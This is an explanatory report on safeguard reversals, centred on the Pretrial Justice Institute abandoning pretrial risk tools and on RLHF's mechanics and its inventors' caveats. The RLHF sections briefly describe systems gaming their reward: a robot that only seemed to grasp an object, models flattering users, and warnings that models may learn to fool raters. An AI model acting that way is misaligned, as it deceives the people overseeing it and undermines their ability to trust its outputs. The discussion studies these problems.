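# When advocates of an AI safeguard later repudiate it, and what drives the reversal

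## What counts as a reversal by a safeguard's own advocates

An AI safeguard is a technique, rule or promise meant to make an AI system safer or fairer. Most safeguards start with a few early advocates who worry about a particular harm. Some of those advocates have later dropped the safeguard or campaigned against it, and a few have since come to support it again.

An early and well-documented example comes from American criminal courts. Many of them use a risk assessment tool, a scoring formula that estimates whether an accused person will miss court or be arrested again if released before trial. The Pretrial Justice Institute, a non-profit that campaigned to keep unconvicted people out of jail, promoted these tools as part of the alternative to money bail. In November 2017 it graded the fifty states in *The State of Pretrial Justice in America*, and a state could earn four of eight possible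 points if more than three quarters of its residents lived where courts used a validated tool. On 7 February 2020, in its *Updated Position on Pretrial Risk Assessment Tools*, the institute announced that the tools "can no longer be a part of our solution", because they rest on data that reflect structural racism.

Many people had objected to the tools before that. In *More than 100 Civil Rights, Digital Justice, and Community-Based Organizations Raise Concerns*, the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights publicised a joint statement urging policymakers to end money bail without replacing it with risk scores. Whether signing the statement was a reversal or only criticism depends on whether the signatory had previously backed the tools.

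An early advocate is a person or organisation that promoted a safeguard when it was new and whose stated aims the safeguard served. The distinction between early advocates and other critics matters because a critic may simply want different things. When an early advocate turns against a safeguard, its aims have usually stayed the same, and the institute insisted in 2020 that its own had. In that case, the evidence, the circumstances, or the people making the decision must have changed.

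### Reversal, revision, lapse and return

Suppose a company promises that outside testers will examine each new model before release. If it later cuts their time from four weeks to three, that is a revision, because the central part of the safeguard remains. If it releases two models without outside testing and says nothing about it, the promise has lapsed. A reversal is public, as when the company declares that it will no longer use outside testers or lobbies against a law that would require them. If it invites the testers back a year later, even on narrower terms, that is a return.

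Whether a change is a revision or a reversal depends on which part of the safeguard was central. Advocates who have just dropped a part have a motive to call it peripheral, so the best guide is what they stressed when they first promoted the safeguard. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, is a hard case because it dropped its promise to pause but kept the policy that had contained the promise. Lapses are also hard to classify, because an advocate's silence may be due to a budget cut, an oversight or an unannounced change of mind, and outsiders often can't tell which. A lapse is therefore not counted as a reversal unless someone announces a change of position, however strong the suspicion.

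In medicine, *Towards understanding the de-adoption of low-value clinical practices* distinguishes replacing a treatment with a better one from reversal, where doctors learn that a current practice is ineffective or harmful. In *Recommendation Reversals in Gastroenterology Clinical Practice Guidelines*, Gholami, Khan and colleagues (2021) counted a reversal only if a medical society recommended against a practice it had earlier recommended and had not replaced the earlier recommendation with a new one. The second condition, which excludes replacements, is worth borrowing for AI, where methods supersede one another quickly and adopting a newer training method does not by itself mean that a laboratory has repudiated the older one.

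### The evidence a reversal needs

Establishing a reversal requires a dated statement of support and a later dated statement or act of opposition. Both must come from the same person or organisation and concern the same safeguard.

That last check takes the most reading, as the Pretrial Justice Institute's own documents show. In February 2020 the institute wrote that it had "consistently opposed" using the tools to make detention decisions, and that it now also opposed using them to set conditions of release such as curfews, drug testing and electronic monitoring. Yet in 2017 it gave full marks for tool use to states where every resident lived in a county that used a tool to inform decisions about "release and detention". The two positions can be reconciled, because a tool can inform a decision without making it, and the 2017 text did mention the legal steps a court must take before it detains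 anyone. Still, the institute had rewarded something closer to detention use than its later wording suggests.

The web page where the Pretrial Justice Institute offers the 2020 statement for download has a third version. According to the summary there, the institute "now" opposes both uses, as if its objection to detention use were new. The institute still reversed its position when it rejected the tools altogether in 2020, but the versions differ on exactly what it gave up, and readers need the original documents to settle that. The same care is needed wherever one word covers several things. For example, a person can support AI regulation one year and oppose a particular bill the next without contradiction.

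A reversal also requires that the same people who advocated the safeguard later reject it, which is harder to check than it seems. Suppose a nine-member board endorses a safeguard by five votes to four. One supporter retires, a sceptic takes the seat, and the next vote goes five to four against. The organisation has reversed its position, but nobody has changed their mind. New leaders can cause the same kind of shift faster, and so can a wave of hiring that changes what the staff as a whole will defend.

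The same people were at the Pretrial Justice Institute in both 2017 and 2020. Cherise Fanno Burdeen signed the opening message of the 2017 grading as chief executive. According to her curriculum vitae, she held leadership posts at the institute from 2006 to July 2021. She lists the 2020 statement among her publications, along with a 2021 article arguing against the tools. Meghan Guevara, who explained the change to reporters, was also on the staff throughout. In *Gratitude, Growth, and New Horizons* (Guevara, 2024), she announced that she was stepping down after ten years.

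But the institute's leadership had changed too. Burdeen's curriculum vitae credits her with setting up a shared leadership model, and by February 2020 Guevara held the title of executive partner. Tenille Patterson joined around the end of 2017 and later co-led the institute. In *Tenille Patterson Announces Departure from PJI*, Patterson (2023) described herself as the first Black executive of "a historically white organization". So at least one leader changed her public position while the organisation was also changing. It is hard to tell from outside how much each change contributed to the reversal, particularly because the 2020 statement is signed only "The PJI Team".

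### Stated reasons and causes

Advocates who reverse usually explain themselves. Their explanation is the stated reason, and it is evidence about the cause without being proof of it.

The Pretrial Justice Institute's main stated reason was biased data. Guevara told The Appeal, in *Criminal Justice Group Drops Support For Pretrial Risk Assessment Tools*, that the change had been "in process for the past two years" and that there was no way around the racial bias in the data. In November 2020, in *The Case Against Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments*, the institute gave more weight to a second reason, that the tools predict behaviour poorly. Desmarais, Monahan and Austin (2021) disputed both reasons in *The Empirical Case for Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments*, arguing that the tools predict new crime with good accuracy and can reduce detention for people of all races when judges use the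 results.

If the three researchers are right, the institute's reasons were bad. The institute may still have sincerely believed them and acted on them, because people often act on mistaken beliefs. Disputes about reversals tend to confuse whether a reason is sound with whether it moved the advocate.

Timing is a better test of cause. The objection about race was not new in 2020. *Pretrial Risk Assessment Can Produce Race-Neutral Results* (2017) says it had been prominent since 2014, when US Attorney General Eric Holder cautioned against using risk assessment in sentencing. The *Joint Statement in Support of the Use of Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments* acknowledged the concern but maintained that it should not deter courts from using the tools. The Pretrial Justice Institute admitted that it had heard the opposition about three years earlier and "did not fully appreciate" it. An objection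 that was available in both 2017 and 2020 can't by itself explain why the institute changed its position between those years. Something gave the old objection new force, perhaps the year of study the institute described, the disappointing results it reported from many places that had attempted reform, or its changing leadership.

Each case therefore requires checking what else had changed in the months before the reversal, including the law, finances, competitors and staff. It also helps to check whether the advocate acted on the same reason elsewhere when doing so was inconvenient. Stated reasons still deserve weight because they come from the people best placed to know, and they are more credible when giving them hurts the speaker. For example, the institute's statement about its own earlier framework, "We were wrong", is harder to dismiss than a claim that circumstances had changed.

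### Language models and their training

Most later disputes concern language models, which are much more complex than risk assessment tools. A language model is a program that continues a given text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It uses a neural network, which consists of many layers of connected units, and the strengths of those connections are the model's weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run or alter the model.

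The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes two main stages of training a model. In pre-training, which takes weeks or months, developers feed the model a huge number of examples while an algorithm adjusts its weights to reduce its mistakes. In post-training, they refine the model, partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards the answers people prefer and penalises the ones they don't.

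A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time, so the group keeps changing, but lawmakers need a fixed threshold. California's SB 53, signed on 29 September 2025, applies to general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, according to the law firm Orrick's guide, *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). The largest training runs probably passed that threshold the same year, according to an estimate relayed in Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*.

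### The seven cases

The seven cases are, in order, risk assessment tools, RLHF, content filters, text watermarks, open weights, government approval of new models, and company promises to pause if protections are not ready. Content filters block or remove unwanted material. A text watermark is a hidden statistical pattern in a model's word choices that a detector with the right key can find. Open weights means publishing a model's trained parameters for anyone to download, run and change.

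All seven cases were chosen because early supporters abandoned the safeguard or because its support came into serious question, so some may not meet the test for a reversal. The cases also can't be used to estimate how often reversals happen, because safeguards that kept their advocates weren't eligible.

It also limits what they can show about causes. In *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, the political scientist Barbara Geddes retested the arguments of three well-known studies in comparative politics on cases chosen without regard to the outcome, and reached different conclusions each time. Similarly, if commercial competition were present in every reversal by an AI company, it might be just as common where companies have kept their safeguards, and would then do little to explain the reversals. *Insights and Pitfalls* notes in its abstract that selection bias should concern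 qualitative researchers even when they don't aim to generalise.

Medical research suggests what a proper count requires. In *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals*, Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues (2019) reviewed 3,017 articles reporting randomised trials and found 396 reversals, or 13%. They counted a practice as reversed if trials had shown it to be no better than an earlier or lesser standard of care, whether or not any doctor had recanted. Gholami and colleagues counted recantations, and found 11 reversals among 129 guideline topics on which a society had published at least two editions. A similar count for AI would have to start from a list of safeguards with dated endorsements, including those that never caused any trouble, and track each one over time.

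Seven hand-picked cases can still refute sweeping claims. One well-documented exception is enough to refute the claim that advocates change position only when new evidence arrives, and gastroenterology has one. Ten of the 11 reversals there came with new evidence. The other concerned a catheter in the pulmonary artery. In 2005 the American Association for the Study of Liver Diseases suggested that doctors consider it for unstable patients with acute liver failure. In 2011 the association advised that such patients rarely need it. It cited no studies for either position.

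## Pretrial risk assessment tools: from bail reform to a source of bias

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is one of the most widely used risk assessment tools in American courts, and scoring it is mostly addition. The Laura and John Arnold Foundation, a philanthropy now called Arnold Ventures, created it in 2013. Researchers began with 1.5 million cases from nearly 300 jurisdictions, according to Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research (APPR), which distributes the tool with the foundation's money. They could use only about half, because in the others the accused had stayed in jail or the data were incomplete. They used that half to pick the nine factors that best predicted what people did after release.

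APPR's *How the PSA Works* lists nine factors: the person's age, whether the current charge is violent, whether another charge was already pending, three kinds of earlier conviction (misdemeanour, felony and violent), recent missed court dates, older missed court dates, and any earlier sentence to incarceration. Race and geography are not inputs, according to the Laura and John Arnold Foundation's *Public Safety Assessment* (2016). The tool uses a different set of factors for each of three predictions: that the person will miss court, be arrested again, or be arrested for a violent offence.

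Suppose police arrest a 22-year-old for shoplifting. She has another charge pending and one misdemeanour conviction, she missed one court date last year, and no court has ever sentenced her to jail. NACDL's *PSA Scoring Grids*, a chart from the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers, gives her these points:

| Factor | Missing court | New arrest | Violent arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 23 | – | 2 | – |
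| Pending charge | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Misdemeanour conviction | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One missed court date in the past two years | 2 | 1 | – |
| Total | 4 | 7 | 2 |

A conversion table turns the first two totals into scores from 1 to 6, and the third into a yes-or-no violence flag. Each court system writes its own rules for matching scores to conditions of release, and the judge can depart from them.

The pending charge adds three points to her new-arrest total, while a past felony conviction would add one. Much of the score can therefore depend on decisions by police and prosecutors before any court has found the person guilty. This became important once people began arguing about biased data.

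### Why reformers wanted a score

Under money bail, a judge sets an amount and the accused stays in jail unless someone pays it. Desmarais, Garrett and Rudin (2019) wrote in *Risk Assessment Tools Are Not A Failed 'Minority Report'* that on any given day American jails hold at least half a million people awaiting trial, many only because they can't afford bail. Judges usually make the first decision within minutes.

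Most people released before trial return to court and stay out of trouble. Reformers such as the Pretrial Justice Institute expected that once judges saw this in the data, they would release more people without requiring money bail. Most state judges must also win elections or reappointment, and Stevenson and Doleac (2018) noted the common belief that voters punish a judge who frees someone who then commits a crime but barely notice when a judge jails someone harmless. A low risk score could help a judge who feared that reaction justify a release.

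New Jersey, which became the showcase for the PSA, adopted it in 2014, partly at the institute's urging, according to *Algorithms Were Supposed to Fix the Bail System. They Haven't* (Simonite, 2020). The changes took effect in 2017 and also eliminated cash bail.

Defence lawyers' organisations also supported the tools. On 10 May 2017 five of them issued the *Joint Statement in Support of the Use of Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments*: the American Council of Chief Defenders (ACCD), Gideon's Promise, the National Association for Public Defense (NAPD), NACDL, and the National Legal Aid and Defenders Association (NLADA). They called for validated tools "in all jurisdictions, as a necessary component of a fair pretrial release system". They set eight conditions, including that defence lawyers help choose the tool and that courts track results by race.

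The five groups offered thin evidence for so strong a demand. New Jersey was releasing people in 90% of cases, but its new system was only months old, and the groups admitted that its exact effect on Black and Hispanic people was "not yet known". For racial fairness, they relied largely on the Arnold foundation's own finding from Kentucky that Black and white defendants with the same risk level failed at nearly the same rate. In May 2017, the idea that the tools would reduce racial disparities in jail was still a prediction.

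### The warnings before February 2020

Objections to the tools had been piling up in public for years before the Pretrial Justice Institute changed its position:

- In 2012 King County, Washington, rejected the tools for its superior courts, partly out of concern that they would perpetuate racial imbalance in its jails. The Pretrial Justice Institute itself recorded this, in an endnote to its November 2020 paper.
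- On 23 May 2016 Angwin, Larson and colleagues (2016), in *Machine Bias*, reported for the news organisation ProPublica that COMPAS, a risk assessment tool in use in Broward County, Florida, was biased against Black people.
- In November 2017, the month in which the institute graded states on their use of tools, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and a New York University centre held a two-day meeting on race and prediction, which led to the ACLU and NYU Center on Race, Inequality, and the Law's *What Does Fairness Look Like?* (2018).
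- On 30 July 2018 the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights (2018) held a press call to launch the civil rights statement, which by then had more than 100 signatories.
- In November 2018 Stevenson and Doleac reported that risk tools had done little to reduce incarceration in Kentucky and Virginia.
- In March 2019 the ACLU came out against the tools nationally, and the five defence groups withdrew their call for universal use.
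- In July 2019 twenty-seven academics urged governments to abandon the tools.
- In December 2019 a Massachusetts commission rejected them, and in January 2020 the Ohio Supreme Court struck them from its proposed bail reforms. Both had racial bias in mind, by Simonite's account.

The ACLU and the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People, both signatories in 2018, wanted to end money bail, as Reason noted at the time. They shared the institute's goal but thought it had picked the wrong means, which made their criticism harder for reformers to discount than criticism from people who wanted to keep money bail.

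The Laura and John Arnold Foundation (2018) replied to the civil rights statement the next day. It said that critics had misunderstood the PSA, which only supplies information that judges can consider or ignore when they make the decision. This answered the charge that a formula was deciding who goes to jail, but it also conceded that the formula can't reduce the number of people in jail unless judges follow it.

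The defence groups partly withdrew their support. ACCD, Gideon's Promise, NAPD, NACDL and NLADA's *Joint Statement* (2019) no longer calls for tools in all jurisdictions, but supports them wherever local defence lawyers and affected communities judge that they will help. The groups cut their list of local success stories and their 2017 line that worries about racial bias should not deter courts from using the tools. They also added that courts should never use a score to justify detention. The groups explained that some public defenders now believed they could win fairer reforms without the tools.

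This is a revision, though a large one, because the groups still supported the tools themselves. NACDL's *Risk Assessment Instruments* page still refers readers to the March 2019 statement.

*Technical Flaws of Pretrial Risk Assessments Raise Grave Concerns* (Barabas, Benjamin and colleagues, 2019) went further, arguing that no technical change could fix the tools because arrest and conviction records reflect what police and courts do as well as what people do. It gave the example of marijuana, which Black and white Americans use at similar rates, although Black people were 83% more likely to be arrested over it at age 22 and 235% more likely at age 27. A tool trained on such records will overestimate the risk that Black people pose. The paper also objected that many tools count any new arrest as a danger to the public, even one for driving on a suspended licence.

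When the Pretrial Justice Institute reversed its position on 7 February 2020, it admitted that its forecast had failed. Some places had released many more people, but many had not, and racial disparities had persisted in both. Tenille Patterson, then an executive partner, told Simonite that disparities had sometimes grown, and that since 2018 the institute had put more emphasis on racial justice and listened more to grassroots groups. The institute took a financial risk by speaking out, which makes its stated reason more believable. The foundation behind the PSA had given it more than $500,000 since 2017.

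### Results in Kentucky, New Jersey and Utah

Kentucky had used some kind of pretrial score since the 1970s. In 2011 a new law made scoring mandatory and set immediate release without a money bond as the default for all defendants rated low or moderate risk. Judges could still override that default. Stevenson and Doleac compared release rates before and after the law took effect.

If judges had always followed the default, the release rate for low-risk and moderate-risk people would have risen by 37 percentage points. Instead it rose by four points, from 63% to 67%, and fell below its starting level within a couple of years. The median judge overrode the default about two-thirds of the time.

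The Intercept (2020) cited a larger figure for Kentucky, from a 2018 study by Stevenson. The study found that the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 points after the law, but that more than half of that gain had disappeared by the start of 2016. This figure covers only releases without bail, while the smaller one covers all releases. If many more people got out without paying but only slightly more got out overall, then most of the early benefit probably went to people who would otherwise have found the money. The change helped them but did little to reduce the number of people in jail.

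A comparison of one state before and after a law can't rule out other causes, and this one doesn't directly test the PSA, which did not exist until 2013. But the override rate is more informative and needs no comparison group. Kentucky's tool mostly failed to reduce detention because judges did not follow its recommendations. The racial results were also discouraging. Simonite described a study in which white defendants in Kentucky were released without bail much more often than Black defendants after the tools were introduced.

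New Jersey looks like the opposite case. State figures published in 2019 showed that the jail population had fallen by nearly half since the reforms, but its racial make-up had hardly changed, at about 50% Black and 30% white. When Simonite asked Patterson for a state where the tools had not worked out, she named New Jersey.

Whether she was right depends on whether one counts the racial share of the jail population or the number of Black people in jail. If a jail system shrinks from 10,000 people to 5,000, and half are Black both before and after, the racial share is unchanged but 2,500 fewer Black people are in jail. A spokesman for the New Jersey courts defended the reforms in a similar way, saying they had kept many Black and Hispanic defendants out of detention. The institute had promised both smaller jails and smaller disparities, but New Jersey achieved only smaller jails.

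It is also unclear how much of the drop was due to the PSA. New Jersey ended cash bail at the same time, and its governors, who appoint its judges, had championed reform. Barabas and colleagues made the general point in 2019 that where outcomes improved, nobody could tell whether the tools were responsible.

A randomised trial can separate the tool's effect from other influences on judges' decisions. Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Triage Score*, analysed 9,855 first arrests in four Utah counties, where chance determined whether the judge saw the PSA. Judges released 18.3% of people without cash bail when they did not see the score and 23.6% when they did. With about 5,000 cases in each group, a gap of that size is very unlikely to be due to chance.

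So showing judges the score moved them towards release, as the reformers of 2017 had hoped, but only modestly. Judges demanded cash bail against its recommendation in 46.1% of all cases when they saw the score, compared with 52.7% when they did not. Utah judges made these decisions from paper files, without a hearing, so the effect could differ in a courtroom with lawyers present. Arnold Ventures paid for part of the research.

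The Utah results came six years too late to influence the institute. They also don't refute its main complaint, since release can rise overall while the gap between racial groups stays the same.

### Why equally accurate scores make unequal mistakes

ProPublica found that COMPAS wrongly labelled Black people as high risk far more often than white people. The Arnold foundation found that the PSA's scores meant the same thing for both groups in Kentucky. The tools and places were different, but for simple arithmetical reasons both findings could have been true of a single tool, even though they seemed to contradict each other.

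Suppose police later arrest 500 of the 1,000 people in group A and 200 of the 1,000 people in group B, and a tool is equally accurate for both groups in two respects. In each group, police later arrest 60% of the people it labels high risk (its positive predictive value, or PPV), and it fails to flag 40% of the people police later arrest (its false negative rate, or FNR).

| | Group A | Group B |
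|---|---|---|
| Later arrested | 500 | 200 |
| Correctly labelled high risk | 300 | 120 |
| Wrongly labelled high risk | 200 | 80 |
| Never arrested | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 40% | 10% |

The last row is the share of people with no later arrest whom the tool labelled high risk anyway. It is four times as high in group A, although the tool treats nobody differently. In general, if p is the share of a group that police arrest later,

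FPR = p/(1−p) × (1−PPV)/PPV × (1−FNR)

The formula follows from the definitions. Multiplying p by (1−FNR) gives the share of the group that the tool flags correctly. Multiplying that share by (1−PPV)/PPV gives the share flagged wrongly, which here means two people for every three flagged correctly. Dividing by (1−p) then gives the false positive rate, the share of people with no later arrest who were flagged. If PPV and FNR are the same for both groups but p differs, the false positive rates must differ too, unless the tool makes no false positives.

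Making the rates match would require a trade-off. Lowering group A's false positive rate to 10% while keeping its PPV at 60% would make the tool miss 85% of the people in group A whom police later arrest. If the PPV were allowed to differ instead, the same label would mean something different for each group. Better engineering can't remove this trade-off, which applies to any tool that sorts people or their words into two categories, including the toxicity filters that websites use on comments.

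In its November 2020 paper, the institute cited a study of 175,000 people arrested in New York City. Among those who were not arrested again, a hypothetical tool would have labelled 23% of Black people, 17% of Hispanic people and 10% of white people as high risk.

This arithmetic means that unequal false positive rates don't prove that a tool is badly built. The same formula applies to a judge who sorts people by hunch. But the complaint about data still stands, because p is based on arrests. If police arrest one group more often for the same conduct, p is too high for that group, and a tool can pass every test of accuracy while predicting police behaviour.

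### The researchers who defended the tools

Desmarais, Garrett and Rudin answered the academics' letter within days, on 19 July 2019. After the institute's reversal, Sarah Desmarais and two other co-authors wrote it an open letter. Nineteen more scholars endorsed the open letter, which became the 2021 article by Desmarais and colleagues.

Their main argument was that judges must estimate risk whether or not they have a tool. Judges do this in a few minutes, using the same criminal record and usually able to see the defendant's race. Decades of research in many fields have found statistical predictions more accurate than unaided human ones. So, they argued, the right test of a tool is whether decisions improve when judges have it, which a study without a comparison group can't show. By this standard, they wrote, the case that tools worsen racial disparities "simply is not there". They also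 pointed out that a published formula is easier to inspect and repair than a judge's intuition.

The two sides often judged the same numbers by different standards. For example, the PSA's predictions of missed court dates in Kentucky scored 0.644 on a common accuracy scale. This means that, given one person who missed court and one who did not, the tool rates the first as higher risk about 64% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The institute called that far too weak to justify restricting anyone's liberty, while other researchers regard it as acceptable for criminal justice.

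The violence flag divided them in the same way. Barabas and colleagues stressed that 92% of the people who received the flag were not arrested for a violent crime. Among people without the flag, the figure was 98%. Flagged people were therefore about four times as likely to face such an arrest (8% against 2%), even though the flag was wrong about most of them. The flag ranks people reasonably well, but validation studies cannot settle whether an 8% chance is enough to jail someone, because that is a question about justice.

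Biased policing can affect the PSA's formula, even though the tool draws mainly on convictions. The PSA also counts pending charges, and its designers weighted the factors in the new-arrest score by how well each one predicted an arrest. This weakens a defense by Desmarais, Garrett and Rudin, who called it inaccurate to say that most tools rely on arrest records and said that using new arrests as the outcome measure was a flaw in how researchers studied the tools. By 2021 Desmarais and her new co-authors accepted that any assessment using official records carries some bias, and they recommended checking tools against convictions, filed charges and people's own reports as well as arrests.

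The defenders have the stronger case on the narrow question of whether courts do better with a tool than without one, and evidence from Utah has since strengthened it. But they never showed that the tools would produce the racial equality that reformers had promised.

### Was the objection to the tools, the data or detention?

The institute rejected the tools regardless of "their science, brand, or age", so a better tool would not have won back its support. In November 2020 it added that even a tool with racially equal results could not address what society treats as a crime or how police enforce the law.

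Concern about detention does not fully explain the institute's reversal. Desmarais and colleagues quoted its call for very narrow use of detention and answered, "We agree." Partnership on AI's *Report on Algorithmic Risk Assessment Tools in the U.S. Criminal Justice System* offered a compromise for anyone who feared only that scores would put people in jail. It suggested that courts might reasonably use the tools to release more people automatically, but never to detain someone without a hearing. The institute had some reason to want that restriction, since 73% of the counties with a tool had told it in 2019 that they used the scores to decide whether to release or detain people. It could have taken the compromise position, but it chose to oppose the tools outright.

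The remaining issue is the data, which poses a difficulty for the institute because judges read the same records. The institute partly acknowledged this, writing that judges who weigh the same items by instinct "only reproduce these effects in a less transparent manner". Taken alone, that is an argument for keeping the tools.

The institute's position makes sense only together with its proposed remedy. It wanted simple rules that release most people, with full hearings for the few whom prosecutors ask to detain, so that far fewer decisions would depend on anyone's criminal record. It objected most to letting such records determine liberty at all, and the tools were the most systematic way of doing so. Dropping the tools is coherent in a state that also adopts those rules and hearings, but if a state changes nothing else, judges go back to reading the records unaided, which is the outcome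 the tools' defenders feared.

Between 2017 and 2020, results from Kentucky and New Jersey tested the reformers' forecast, which may have given the old objection new force. However, Patterson dated the institute's new emphasis on racial justice to 2018, before New Jersey published its figures. The institute's own account does not separate the effect of the new evidence from that of its changed priorities, which came in the same period.

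### The tools and the institute in 2025 and 2026

The tools are still in use despite their former advocate's opposition. Imai and colleagues wrote in June 2026 that dozens of American jurisdictions still give judges the PSA. Researchers are also still testing it. *Public Safety Assessment in Pennington County* (2025), for example, comes from Policy Research Associates, where Desmarais worked when she wrote her 2021 defence.

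The Pretrial Justice Institute has kept to its 2020 position and nearly run out of money. In May 2025 it announced that it had lost one million dollars in support (Pretrial Justice Institute, 2025). Its executive director, Marroquín (2025), wrote in *Under Attack but Not Defeated* that a government grant had ended in April and that more than twenty funding proposals had brought in nothing. On 18 November 2025 she announced a "generative pause". The four remaining staff went part-time that month and were to become advisers in January 2026. Two existing projects were to continue into early 2026, and volunteers would run the organisation until it could raise more money. Marroquín blamed funders who had moved their money elsewhere and did not mention risk assessment tools.

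## Reinforcement learning from human feedback: a safety method whose inventors always called it incomplete

The researchers who developed RLHF at OpenAI and DeepMind promised less for it than the Pretrial Justice Institute had for risk scores. In 2017 they presented it as a step towards safe AI, and some of them were soon working on what should follow it. People who worry about AI safety have since criticised RLHF harshly. Whether any of its inventors have also turned against it depends on what they said about it at the start.

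### How preferences become a training signal

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues considered goals that are easy to recognise but hard to write down, such as having a robot scramble an egg well. A programmer would have to define "well scrambled" as a formula based on the robot's sensor readings, and a robot trained to maximise that formula may still scramble the egg badly. They proposed to show people two attempts, ask which was better, and train a second neural network to learn the goal from the answers.

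With a language model, the process starts with comparisons. The model writes two or more answers to the same prompt, and a paid rater says which is best. Developers then fit a reward model, a separate network that gives each answer a number r. The difference between two answers' numbers should predict how often raters prefer one to the other:

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

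The function σ turns any number into a probability. If two answers have equal rewards, the formula predicts that raters will split evenly. A reward gap of 1 predicts that 73% of raters will prefer the higher-scoring answer, and a gap of 3 predicts 95%. Christiano and colleagues pointed out that chess ratings work the same way, since the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other.

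In the last stage the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. No person has to read these answers, which keeps the method affordable. But the reward model only approximates what raters want, and a language model under enough pressure will find answers that score well for bad reasons. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. On average, training maximises

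r(answer) − β × ln(π(answer)/π₀(answer))

where π is the probability that the new model gives the answer, π₀ is the probability that the starting model gave it, and β sets the price of drifting.

Suppose a user asks for an opinion on a business plan, and only two answers are possible. One is agreeable and the other is blunt. The starting model gives each half the time, and raters prefer the agreeable one 60% of the time. The odds in its favour are 60 to 40, or 1.5, so the reward gap is ln 1.5, about 0.405. If p is the new probability of the agreeable answer, the average objective is highest where

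0.405 − β × ln(p/(1−p)) = 0

which gives odds of 1.5^(1/β). With β = 0.1, training multiplies the original even odds by 1.5 to the tenth power, about 58, and the model gives the agreeable answer about 98% of the time.

| β | Odds multiplied by | Share of agreeable answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 69% |
| 0.2 | 7.6 | 88% |
| 0.1 | 58 | 98% |

At β = 1 the model reproduces the raters' split, and at lower values it exaggerates that split. Although no rater in this example was careless or dishonest, users will almost never see the blunt answer that two in five raters preferred. The reward model also scores the answers the same way whether everyone found the agreeable one slightly nicer or a majority liked it and a minority thought it dangerous.

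Raising β would help with flattery but would hurt elsewhere, because the penalty applies equally to changes that nearly everyone wants. At β = 1, an answer that 95% of raters reject would still turn up one time in twenty. (The arithmetic assumes that training reaches the optimum. Real training only gets near it, and real prompts have far more than two possible answers.)

### From a simulated backflip to InstructGPT

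The 2017 experiments used simulated robots and Atari games. Contractors watched pairs of clips one or two seconds long and took three to five seconds to choose between them. On eight robotics tasks, programs trained with 700 comparisons and no access to the true score did nearly as well as programs trained on that score. The researchers also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips with 900 comparisons in less than an hour. Results on Atari were more mixed. In the game Qbert, the program trained on human choices never learned to beat the first level.

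This early version had no β penalty. Christiano and colleagues instead kept asking for new comparisons throughout training. When they collected all the feedback at the beginning, the program playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, because the reward model had captured only part of the goal, and the rallies went on indefinitely.

OpenAI then applied the method to GPT-3, its 2020 language model, as described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). It hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote examples of good answers for GPT-3 to imitate and then ranked sets of four to nine answers. A set of nine yields 36 pairwise comparisons. OpenAI fitted a reward model to these rankings and trained GPT-3 to score well on it, with the drift penalty applied. It called the resulting models InstructGPT.

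Raters preferred the smallest InstructGPT model, with 1.3 billion parameters, to the original GPT-3, with 175 billion. When the two models were the same size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. The safety results were weaker. InstructGPT produced about 25% less toxic text than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respectful language, but no less without that request. When asked for toxic text, it produced more than GPT-3 did. It also showed no improvement over GPT-3 on tests for social bias.

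RLHF produced only part of the gain. Raters preferred models trained only to imitate the contractors' examples over plain GPT-3, and training on comparisons improved the models further.

The procedure used less than 2% of the computing power used to train GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for OpenAI's customers, such training was a better investment than building larger models. They also cared about cost for safety reasons. Developers may skip any technique that makes a model worse at its other tasks, a loss that researchers call an alignment tax, so a safety method needs to be inexpensive and preserve performance if companies are to use it. RLHF met that requirement so well that it also made the product better, and this later became the main criticism of it.

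### What its advocates warned, and when

OpenAI promoted InstructGPT with some confidence. On 27 January 2022 it announced significant progress on "The Alignment Problem", the difficulty of getting AI systems to do what people want, according to Kahn (2022), in *OpenAI says its making progress on “The Alignment Problem”*. A reader of that announcement could easily have expected more of RLHF than its developers did. Their own reservations go back much further:

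- On 13 June 2017, Dario Amodei, Paul Christiano and Alex Ray wrote in OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) that the method is only as good as the evaluator's sense of what looks right. They described a robot that was supposed to grasp an object and instead put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it.
- In November 2018, Jan Leike, an author of the 2017 paper, and others published *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018). Ouyang and colleagues later listed it among several proposals for superhuman systems that use RLHF as a building block.
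- In March 2022, Ouyang and colleagues called their models "neither fully aligned nor fully safe" and noted that they usually followed instructions even when this could cause harm.
- The same month Leike published an essay with a section headed "Reinforcement learning from human feedback won't scale", as Buteau, in *Lessons from Jan Leike*, records.
- On 24 August 2022, Leike, John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu wrote in OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022) that they did not expect RLHF to be sufficient for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities. They warned that models might learn to tell evaluators what they want to hear.
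- On 5 December 2022, in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach*, Leike predicted that models would at some point learn to fool the people rating them.
- On 25 January 2023, Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, wrote that he had believed since 2015 that simple versions of the approach would run into difficulties and might prove unworkable.
- In summer 2023, Leike told the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, that "we fundamentally don't think that RLHF will scale".

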